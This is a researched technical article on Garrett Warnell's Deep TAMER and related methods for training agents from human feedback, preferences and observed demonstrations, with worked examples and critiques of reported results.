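# Garrett Warnell and Deep TAMER: learning from human evaluative feedback

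## Garrett Warnell, TAMER and the methods that led to RLHF

Garrett Warnell is a research scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studies how people can teach machines and how robots can navigate on their own. His best-known work is Deep TAMER, a 2018 method that trains an agent from a person's live judgments of its behaviour. He is also a visiting researcher at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), where he has worked in the laboratory of computer scientist Peter Stone. His UT Austin profile, *Garrett Warnell*, lists bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer engineering from Michigan State University (2009), and a master's degree (2013) and a doctorate (2014) in electrical engineering from the University of Maryland.

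Warnell's public statements are mostly about training machines quickly. In the Army news release *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, Conant (2018) reports his argument that soldiers who work beside autonomous machines will need to teach them quickly how to behave in new environments. He told The Daily Texan, the university's student newspaper, that he wanted people to be able to "train and retrain machines to do all kinds of things very quickly", and gave robot reconnaissance in search and rescue as an example. Web and news searches found no statement by him on AI risk or AI governance.

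Some vocabulary is needed before the methods. An *agent* is a program or robot that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent acts on; in Tetris, that means the blocks on the board and the piece about to fall. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In *reinforcement learning* the agent finds a policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises

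r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A γ close to 1 makes the agent far-sighted. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters.

This approach has two practical drawbacks. Somebody has to write a reward that captures the task, and the agent may need thousands of attempts to learn it, which is impractical for a task like keeping a car on the road.

### TAMER

W. Bradley Knox was Stone's doctoral student when the two proposed a way around both problems. *TAMER*, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (Knox and Stone, 2008), replaced the environment's reward with a signal from a person. The trainer watches the agent and gives *evaluative feedback*, for instance by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The trainer does not have to perform the task or explain what went wrong.

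The agent uses this feedback as labels for supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. The function is the *feedback model*, written Ĥ(s,a): a prediction of the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s. At every time step the agent runs through the same loop:

1. It reads any feedback h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h minus the prediction, and shifts the model's weights a little to shrink that error.
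3. It observes the new state and computes Ĥ for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

The agent does not update Ĥ, its learned estimate of the trainer's feedback, when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. It can therefore keep using Ĥ to choose actions after the trainer has left.

In Tetris, Knox and Stone described the board with 22 numbers, including the column heights and the count of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). They represented each possible placement of a piece by how it would change those numbers, and Ĥ was a weighted sum of the changes. After a trainer criticises a few placements that create holes, the weight on holes turns negative and the agent avoids holes on boards it has not seen before.

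TAMER is *myopic*, meaning that the agent takes the action with the best predicted immediate feedback and never adds up future feedback. On a UT Austin page about the framework, Knox describes this as a discount factor of 0. This would work badly with an ordinary reward. Many Tetris placements clear no line, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would often have no basis for choosing between placements. Human feedback works because the trainer's judgment already takes long-term effects into account. A trainer who sees a piece seal off a gap can press the bad key at once, knowing that the gap will cause problems later in the game.

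Adding up the feedback can even do harm. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research in which agents that treated feedback as reward fell into cycles of behaviour that kept earning praise. Myopia is still a design choice, though, and Knox later reported successful learning from human feedback with a high discount factor, which he thought pointed to methods more powerful than TAMER.

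Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that an agent that always took the action with the highest predicted feedback usually did not get stuck. Criticism lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one, and the agent then tries that action. The agent can still miss a good action that the trainer does not know about.

### Which action did the trainer mean?

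In Tetris the agent made less than one decision per second, so the trainer could judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a person reacts to one. Deciding which actions the feedback refers to is called *credit assignment*.

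Knox and Stone started from a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. A time step's credit is the probability that the step was the one the trainer had in mind, which is the area under the distribution between the step's start and its end. For Mountain Car they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives exactly as a step ends, the four most recent steps share the credit like this:

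| Step | Seconds before the key press | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Each credit is the overlap divided by the window's length of 0.4 seconds, and the credits sum to 1. The agent then averages the features of the four steps in proportion to their credit and makes a single update. As an invented example, suppose Ĥ predicted 0.4, 0 and 0.8 for the three steps that carry credit, in the order of the table. The averaged prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the trainer's feedback was +1, the error is 0.6, and the agent adjusts the weights to reduce it.

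The calculation assumes that the trainer was judging a single step. Knox and Stone conceded that this would sometimes be false, but they expected it to do little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps anyway.

### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, four of them without any computer science background, trained Tetris agents. Each practised for two runs before the one Knox and Stone reported. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. The nearest competitor in the 2009 comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines.

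Slower methods eventually cleared far more lines than TAMER. A genetic algorithm peaked at 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, and a method that searched directly for good policies reached 348,895 after 5,000, though neither had learned anything in its first 500. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent would not improve. In 2008 Knox and Stone suspected that the problem lay in their update rule and in the weighted sum, which may be too simple to capture a person's feedback. TAMER's advantage was therefore in learning speed, and even the count of three games leaves out the practice its trainers had.

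In the Mountain Car study, nineteen trainers each trained an agent for three runs of twenty episodes, with the first run counted as practice. The study compared the TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for total reward over 3 episodes and the other for total reward over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and were comparable to it after that. The best five trainers produced agents that beat both versions, while the worst five produced agents that did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

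Both tasks relied on features that a specialist had picked by hand. Warnell told Conant that TAMER "implicitly requires an expert programmer". Deep TAMER removes that requirement by learning from images.

### The objection from COACH

TAMER models human feedback as a function of state and action. If people also take into account how well the agent has been doing lately, the same action in the same state will get different feedback at different times, and no such function can fit that feedback.

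MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to train it to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain green cells, and they scored every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog was actually following a script. For two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode every dog took the same acceptable route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. Participants gave the first step of that route an average score of +9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. The positive average is small compared with a standard deviation of 22.2, but it differed significantly from the average of each other group (p < 0.01).

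MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the *advantage function*:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy, V^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows that policy, and Q^π(s,a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is how much better a is than the agent's usual behaviour. This accounts for the dog experiment, since a mediocre step is an improvement for a bad dog and a lapse for a good one. It also accounts for trainers praising less as training goes on, since a good action's advantage falls to zero once it becomes the agent's usual behaviour.

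Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses positive feedback to raise the probability of recent actions and negative feedback to lower it, without learning a model of the feedback. They compared it with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned.

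TAMER forgets because it treats each piece of feedback as the correct value for the action. Suppose a burst of praise has pushed the prediction for "stay" up to 5, while "move forward" stands at 3 (again, invented numbers). The robot stays, the trainer approves with a single +1, and TAMER pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1. Once it drops below 3, the robot drives off, so praise has made it do the wrong thing. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure consistently in a scenario built for the purpose. Their wider robot comparison is weaker evidence, because one trainer, a co-author, taught all the behaviours and used the strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

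Knox and Stone had anticipated part of the problem. In 2008 and 2009 they called human feedback a moving target, because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose learning rules that let new data override old data. Those rules handle slow drift, but they don't help with the TurtleBot that drove off, which failed because the newest data overrode what it had learned before.

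In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues examined three kinds of feedback that trainers plausibly give, including advantage feedback, and found that COACH could behave sub-optimally with each. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

### Preference comparisons and RLHF

The method that later spread to language models asks people for comparisons instead of scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. They found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them.

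A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and chess ratings work on a similar principle. While people continue to compare clips and the reward model is updated, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of predicted rewards. TAMER's agent instead chooses the action with the highest immediate predicted reward.

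With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The agent beat the conventional algorithm at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare against, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour. People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

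Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's work and note that TAMER also learns a reward function, but they call its algorithm "less similar" to their own and its tasks much simpler. They say that their basic approach instead follows Akrour and co-workers (2012 and 2014), and that their way of collecting comparisons follows Wilson and co-workers (2012). Both TAMER and the 2017 method fit a model to human judgments, then use the model in place of the human. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, Lambert (2025) lists TAMER among the first papers with an approach like modern RLHF and places COACH and Deep TAMER in the same early history.

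Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) now usually means a way of training language models. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preference comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. Researchers began applying RLHF to language models in 2019, and it became widely known when OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT.

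The September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. RLHF shapes style and preferences that are hard to specify, while newer reinforcement learning methods train on problems whose answers a program can check. The core of the reward model has hardly changed. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) still starts from human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula, but people compare whole answers instead of video clips.

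### A formal link between TAMER and preference learning

Knox returned to the subject in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), which ties preference comparisons to myopic choice. He and his colleagues doubt that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. In a task where every step has a reward of −1, a two-step clip of an agent walking towards the goal and a two-step clip of it walking away both total −2. The standard model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, but most people would prefer the one in which the agent is heading for the goal.

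*Regret* captures the difference by measuring how far an agent's actions fall short of the best available ones. A step in the wrong direction loses one point and leaves the agent one step farther from the goal, which loses another. Each such step therefore has a regret of 2, so the clip with two of them has a regret of 4, while the other clip has a regret of 0. The regret of a single action is −A*(s,a), where A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is again the advantage function, now measured against the best possible policy instead of the agent's current one.

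If people do compare by regret, fitting the Bradley–Terry model yields an estimate of A*, even though its users believe they have learned a reward. In every state, the best action has A* = 0 and any worse action has a negative value. If A* is then used as a reward, the best total an agent can collect from any state is 0, so it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest A*, without looking ahead, whatever the discount factor.

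That is also TAMER's rule for choosing an action. MacGlashan and colleagues had suggested reading the feedback TAMER learns from as samples of Q*. Q* and A* differ only by V*(s), which is the same for every action in a given state, so they rank the actions identically. Knox and colleagues do not mention TAMER in the 2023 paper, so the connection is an inference from the mathematics. It also depends on how people judge, and Knox and colleagues accept that regret does not describe every human preference.

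The argument applies to chatbots. Knox and colleagues observe that RLHF for systems such as ChatGPT treats each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. (The discount factor of 1 that Lambert gives for RLHF applies between the fragments of text within a reply.) They found no justification for ignoring later turns if the reward model has really learned rewards, but none is needed if it has learned A*. Problems arise when developers use an imperfect estimate of A* as a reward over many steps, because the estimate's highest value in each state is not exactly 0 and the errors add up. In small grid-world tests, this gave some agents an arbitrary bias toward finishing the task early or never finishing it.

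## Deep TAMER: learning Atari Bowling from 15 minutes of feedback

TAMER's Tetris agent worked from 22 numbers that a specialist had chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had an agent learn from the screen instead, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The agent sees about 20 images a second and responds to each with one of four actions: do nothing, move up, move down or bowl. It positions the player, releases the ball, and can curve it once on its way down the lane. Scoring follows ten-pin bowling without the extra balls after the tenth frame, so a perfect game is worth 270 points.

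Conventional reinforcement learning does badly at Bowling, probably because points are rare and arrive well after the actions that earned them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives average scores of 35.2 for random play and 146.5 for a human player. Its algorithm, Double DQN, scored 62.3, or 69.0 after tuning. But a person watching the game can tell a good throw from a bad one within seconds.

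### From the screen to a prediction

As in TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, Ĥ(s,a). Deep TAMER changes how the agent computes and learns Ĥ. Each state consists of the two most recent game images in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers. One person's key presses are hardly enough to train a large image network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues split the network in two.

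The front half, the encoder, compresses the 51,200 numbers to 100. Warnell and colleagues trained it before the human training began, as part of an *autoencoder*. In an autoencoder, a second network (the decoder) reconstructs the original images from the compressed numbers, and training adjusts both networks until the reconstructions resemble the originals. The training images came from an agent that acted at random. The encoder's 76,035 parameters stay fixed during the human training.

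The back half of the network turns the 100 numbers into four predictions, one per action. It has two layers of 16 units and about 2,000 parameters, which are the only ones the trainer's feedback adjusts.

To learn more from each signal, the agent also keeps a *replay buffer*, a store of all past feedback and the steps each signal might refer to. TAMER learns from each step only once. Deep TAMER makes an update as soon as feedback arrives, so that the trainer has an immediate effect, and also makes one every 10 steps using feedback drawn at random from the buffer. Trainers gave about one signal per 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent makes about four updates from new feedback and ten from the buffer.

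Replay should reduce the kind of forgetting that MacGlashan and colleagues produced on the TurtleBot, but it doesn't address their deeper objection that feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey that Warnell co-wrote, describes TAMER's model of feedback as policy-independent. Deep TAMER keeps that model, and its buffer has no size limit, so if trainers become stricter, the agent still learns from their earlier, more lenient judgments. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence.

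### A separate error for each step

Deep TAMER still divides each signal among recent steps as TAMER does, with w standing for a step's credit. For feedback h, the loss on that step is

w[Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

TAMER instead adds up the weighted predictions for all the steps and compares the sum with h:

½[h − Σ wĤ(s,a)]²

Suppose two steps have a credit of 0.5 each, the feedback is 1, and Ĥ predicts 2 for one step and 0 for the other. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so TAMER's error is zero and it changes nothing. In Deep TAMER, each prediction is off by 1, so the update lowers the first and raises the second, moving both towards 1.

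Over many signals, this loss moves the prediction for an action towards the weighted average of all the feedback assigned to it. An irrelevant movement just before a good throw therefore also gets credit for the throw, and the agent can only correct this after seeing the same movement precede bad throws. Warnell and colleagues hypothesised that separate errors fit the way people give feedback better than one error for the whole window. They did not test the new loss apart from the other changes.

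The windows are also wide enough to overlap. With delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds and 20 steps a second, each covers about 76 steps. A new signal arrives about every 1.25 seconds, so a typical step falls within the windows of three signals.

### The Bowling experiment

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Warnell and colleagues first had each person play two full games to measure their own skill. Each trainer then practiced giving feedback for 10 minutes. After that, the experimenter reset the agent, and the trainer had 15 minutes to train it, typically giving on the order of 1,000 signals. For comparison, nine trainers used the original TAMER under the same procedure.

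After 7 minutes of feedback, the Deep TAMER agents scored higher on average than their trainers. By 15 minutes, they had also passed a professional game tester's average score, taken from earlier Atari research. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who trained them, and the other three matched their trainers.

The TAMER agents learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, since a weighted sum of pixel values is too simple to predict a trainer's reactions to a game screen. TAMER is therefore a weak baseline, and giving it the encoder's 100 numbers as input would have helped show how much of the gain came from the encoder rather than the rest of the method.

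Double DQN and A3C, two reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the game's score, also made no progress in 15 minutes, as Warnell and colleagues expected. Even after full-length training of 50 to 100 million steps, such algorithms score only about 35 to 70 points.

The strongest competitor, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), also used human help. It starts from recordings of a person playing and trains a network to rate the person's action above the alternatives. The agent then keeps learning by trial and error from the game's score, for up to 200 million steps. It beat its best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games, but not in Bowling, where Deep TAMER outscored it. Warnell and colleagues concluded that feedback has an advantage over demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge.

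They also compared two assumptions about the trainer's delay. One was the wide, even window (0.2 to 4 seconds in their description of the method, 0.28 to 4 in this comparison). The other was a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds and averages 0.56. Agents trained with the even window did better. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. The even window puts more than half its credit in that range, while the gamma distribution puts less than 1% there. The comparison was small, with nine trainers in one group and eight in the other.

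Warnell and colleagues tested one game and, apart from the delay distribution, one set of design choices, which they had picked by intuition. A wide search would take too many human training sessions. Two games are also too few to measure how well a person bowls, so the count of six out of nine is rough. The comparison with the professional is more reliable, although the Army's news release by Conant slightly overstates it by calling the agents "superhuman". The professional averaged only about 150 of the 270 possible points, according to Xiao, Clark and colleagues in *FRESH* (2020). Their method reached about 180 on the same game by having people mark recorded play as good or bad and adding the resulting signal to the game's score.

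### Is the expert programmer gone?

Warnell's remark to Conant about TAMER's expert programmer continued: "With Deep TAMER, we no longer need the expert programmer."

Nobody gave the Bowling agent features for the positions of the ball or pins, and the trainers only had to watch and judge its play.

Warnell and colleagues still had to choose the number of images in a state, the size of the encoder and the data to train it on. Data from random play was good enough to train the encoder for Bowling, where every game takes place on the same lane. It would be less useful for a game whose later levels a random player never reaches, because the data would include no images of those levels.

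Choosing the delay window takes even more knowledge of the task. Four seconds suits a game in which people wait for pins to fall, and the gamma distribution did worse because it ignored that habit. Later researchers had to choose new windows for other tasks. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used 0.2 to 2 seconds for tasks in Minecraft, after what they call prolonged but informal tuning of all their settings. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, kept the four-second window for Bowling but shortened it to one second for two navigation tasks. Deep TAMER therefore still needs an expert to prepare the system for each new task, though not to describe the state.

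### A contemporary of preference learning

Deep TAMER appears in histories of RLHF, but Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on preference comparisons came out first and does not descend from it. Warnell and colleagues cite that paper and claim that Deep TAMER differs from it in two ways.

First, in the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent keeps practising in a simulator while people compare clips. A robot in the field may not have a simulator. Deep TAMER's agent learns only from what it does in front of the trainer.

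The second is the number of steps. Warnell and colleagues write that the other method took around 10 million steps during the interaction and theirs took "just a few thousand", few enough for a consumer laptop. Their figure for Deep TAMER looks too low. Fifteen minutes at 20 steps a second is 18,000 steps, and even the 7 minutes that the average agent needed to overtake the trainers is 8,400. The rate of feedback also suggests a higher figure. At one signal per 25 steps, 18,000 steps would yield 720 signals, which is close to the reported 1,000, while 3,000 steps would yield only 120. Even so, 10 million steps is more than 500 times 18,000, and Christiano and colleagues in fact ran their Atari agents for 50 million.

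Christiano and colleagues tried to save human time, while Deep TAMER's developers tried to limit how much experience the agent needed. Christiano and colleagues assumed that simulated experience is cheap and human time is expensive. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. To them, learning only while a person gives feedback appeared infeasible in games like Atari's, which need thousands of hours of experience. Deep TAMER learned this way in Bowling, but Bowling was not among the seven Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried, so the two methods were not tested on the same task. Bowling also suits a myopic agent unusually well, because each throw is a short episode whose result the trainer sees almost at once.

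### Harder tasks

In the first of these later tests, Arumugam and colleagues used Deep TAMER as a baseline for Deep COACH, their neural-network version of COACH. In one Minecraft task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Agents trained with either method reached the block reliably after a few episodes, though the Deep TAMER agent needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed at all.

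The other task was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. The Deep TAMER agent stopped often and sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the overlapping windows, because feedback on one turn was also applied to the opposite turn just before it. In some runs the agent forgot what it had learned and never recovered, with or without a replay buffer. The only trainers were two of the paper's authors, who knew both algorithms and had designed one of them, so the results are little evidence of how the algorithms would perform with ordinary users.

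GUIDE had a much larger test group of 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Nicholas Waytowich, who had worked on Deep TAMER, co-authored GUIDE. Trainers gave feedback for 10 minutes by moving a mouse over a scale, which produced a continuous stream of scores instead of occasional key presses. A second network learned to imitate the trainer and supplied feedback for another 10 minutes after the person stopped.

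Zhang and colleagues had to adapt Deep TAMER for the comparison because the original agent computes Ĥ for every action and picks the action with the highest value, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as positions on a map. They added a second network that learns to propose the action with the highest predicted feedback.

On a modified version of Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, including reinforcement learning without a trainer. In this version, an action sets where the ball starts, where it begins to curve and which way it curves. Much of the difficulty in the Atari original was working out which of dozens of small movements produced the result, and the agent no longer has to do that.

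The other two tasks took place in mazes that the agent could only partly see. In one it searched for a treasure, and in the other it chased a fleeing opponent. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of the adapted Deep TAMER.

GUIDE's agent also received the task's own reward, so that gap does not show that Deep TAMER makes worse use of feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes Deep TAMER as "reward replacement", since the agent maximises predicted feedback in place of a task reward. GUIDE adds the two together and also counts future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99. Either change could account for much of the gap in a maze, where a sensible step may be rewarded only much later. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

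They also found that people who did better on cognitive tests, such as rotating shapes in their heads, tended to train better agents. The strength of this link is unclear because the correlation coefficient they report, 7.522, must be a mistake. Such coefficients cannot exceed 1.

Other researchers are trying to collect feedback without a mouse or keyboard. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood flow in the brain, so people can guide an agent without speaking or moving.

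### Inconsistent and mistaken trainers

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the live scores from GUIDE's 50 trainers and found that the same trainer often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that trainers reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal.

To fix this, Ji and Chen turned the scores into preference comparisons. They assume that the trainer's standard stays constant within a window of 10 consecutive scores, about 5 seconds, and compare every clip in the window with every other, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, a clip scored 0.6 is preferred to one scored 0.2, while clips scored 0.60 and 0.55 tie. Ji and Chen then fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, as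 in RLHF, and use it to continue training the agent after the person has left.

On all three tasks, this method outperformed GUIDE's direct prediction of scores when it used the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. A second version, in which the 50 trainers' reward models vote on each comparison, did best on all three tasks and outperformed a reward that experts had designed by hand in both maze tasks. The 15 trainers with the lowest test scores contributed to the vote almost in proportion to their numbers, making up 30% of the group and casting between 28.96% and 30% of the winning votes, depending on the task.

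Ji and Chen's results count against Deep TAMER's central assumption, that a person's feedback follows one fixed function of state and action, although the two did not test Deep TAMER itself. The results also suggest that live scores contain better information than a direct fit can extract, at least when the scores come from several people.

Trainers can also press the wrong key. Li, Das and Taylor (2024) simulated this in *CANDERE-COACH* by randomly flipping the +1 or −1 feedback of a scripted teacher. An agent that fits the average feedback can in principle still learn despite many such errors. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a good action averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and a bad one −0.2, so the good action still scores higher. But the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.4, and the agent needs far more feedback to detect it.

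Li and colleagues filter the feedback with a classifier that first learns from a small set of correct labels. In each batch of feedback, the classifier keeps the labels that fit its predictions and reverses some of those that fit worst. They built the filter mainly for Deep COACH but also tried it with Deep TAMER on Cart Pole, a simple task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. With 30% of the labels wrong, Deep TAMER learned the task with the filter but deteriorated without it. At 40%, the filter still helped, but the agent did much worse than at 30%.

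The filter must be given the error rate in advance, and it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Trainers whose standards rise violate this assumption, because their early praise is consistently too generous. Li and colleagues leave uneven errors and tests with human trainers to future work.

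## Imitation from observation and transfer from simulator to robot

Deep TAMER learns from a person's judgments. Warnell has also worked on learning from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of someone performing the task. The simplest way to use them is *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning on pairs of states and actions. A video shows the states but not the actions. For example, a film of someone pouring tea shows how the hand and the pot moved, but not the signals that moved the muscles, and a robot needs to know which commands to send to its motors. *Imitation from observation* is learning from recordings that show states without actions.

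### Inferring the missing actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, had the agent first find out what its own actions do. Their method, BCO, has four steps:

1. Before it sees any demonstration, the agent acts at random and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. It trains an *inverse dynamics model* on these records. Given two successive states, the model estimates how likely each action is to have led from the first to the second, P(a | s, s′).
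3. It applies the model to every pair of successive states in the demonstration and takes the most likely action as the demonstrator's.
4. It trains a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrated states and the inferred actions.

In a hypothetical example, a cart on a track moves 1 cm for each unit of command. The model learns this rule from random driving. If a demonstration shows the cart going from 10 cm to 14 cm, the model infers a command of 4, and the policy learns to issue that command at 10 cm.

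The inverse dynamics model only has to describe the agent's own body. In a task called Reacher, a simulated arm has to touch a target whose position changes in every episode. Torabi and colleagues gave the model data about the arm but not the target, so the same model could be used for other tasks with that arm.

They tested BCO on Reacher, Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Ant, a task in which a simulated four-legged body has to run as fast as it can. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the demonstrations were numerical data from the simulator, not video. All three competing methods also used the demonstrator's actions. One was ordinary behavioural cloning. The other two, feature expectation matching (FEM) and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), learn by trial and error after they receive the demonstration.

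With ten demonstrations, GAIL and FEM needed at least 40 times as many practice steps as BCO to reach the same performance. BCO also did all its practice before seeing any demonstrations, from 1,000 steps for Cart Pole to 500,000 for Ant, so it could imitate a new demonstration without further trial and error.

In Cart Pole every method matched the demonstrator. BCO came close to GAIL in Ant and beat it in Reacher when there were few demonstrations, but in Mountain Car it did worse than all three competitors. Torabi and colleagues do not explain this, but a likely cause is that a car driven at random seldom gets far up either hill, so the model has few examples of what the controls do there. An optional extension of BCO lets the agent try out its policy, add the results to its data and retrain both the model and the policy. This improved the results, but it requires some practice after the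 demonstration, which BCO otherwise avoids. With a single Mountain Car demonstration, the lightest version of the extension took an average of 6,825 steps beyond the original 2,000.

### Judging transitions with a discriminator

In BCO, as in all behavioural cloning, a small mistake can take the agent to a state that no demonstration covers. It then has nothing to copy and will probably make a bigger mistake. For example, an agent that stumbles while learning to stand doesn't get to practise walking.

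The same three researchers avoided this problem with a second method, GAIfO, as Torabi, Warnell and Stone reported in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018). GAIfO does not infer actions at all. It trains a *discriminator*, a network that looks at two successive states and outputs a number D(s,s′) between 0 and 1. The output should be near 0 if the transition came from the demonstrator and near 1 if it came from the imitator. The agent's reward is

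−log D(s,s′)

A transition that the discriminator rates at 0.9 gives the agent a reward of about 0.1, and one rated at 0.1 gives about 2.3. The agent improves its policy by reinforcement learning, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Because the agent practises with its own policy, it encounters its own mistakes during training and can learn to correct them.

GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, whose discriminator also sees actions, in a set of simulated pendulum and walking tasks. BCO kept a double pendulum upright but did poorly at swinging up a pendulum, hopping and walking. When GAIfO learned from images of the demonstrator, it fell short of the demonstrator but matched an agent that also worked from images and had the true reward, so the shortfall was probably not due to the missing actions. Its drawback is that, unlike the basic version of BCO, it needs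 a new round of trial and error for each task.

Researchers are still developing both approaches. The 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* distinguishes methods that clone inferred actions from methods that turn observed behaviour into a reward.

In all these experiments the demonstrator and the imitator had the same body, but a robot's body differs from that of a person in an online video, and the robot may be unable to make the same movement. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) extends BCO to check whether the robot can reproduce the demonstrated movement. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) finds that earlier methods did not fully solve the problem of transitions that the robot cannot reproduce, and gives those transitions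 less weight.

### Labelling video at scale

Inverse dynamics models now help turn large collections of video into training data. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes Video PreTraining, a 2022 project that trained such a model on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known actions. The model then labelled a far larger set of internet videos, and an agent trained on those labels learned to mine diamonds.

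Some robotics researchers label synthetic videos of robots. DreamGen, which *VeriTouch* (2026) summarises, generates videos of a robot handling objects and then infers the actions in them. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) converts videos of people into videos of a robot before labelling them.

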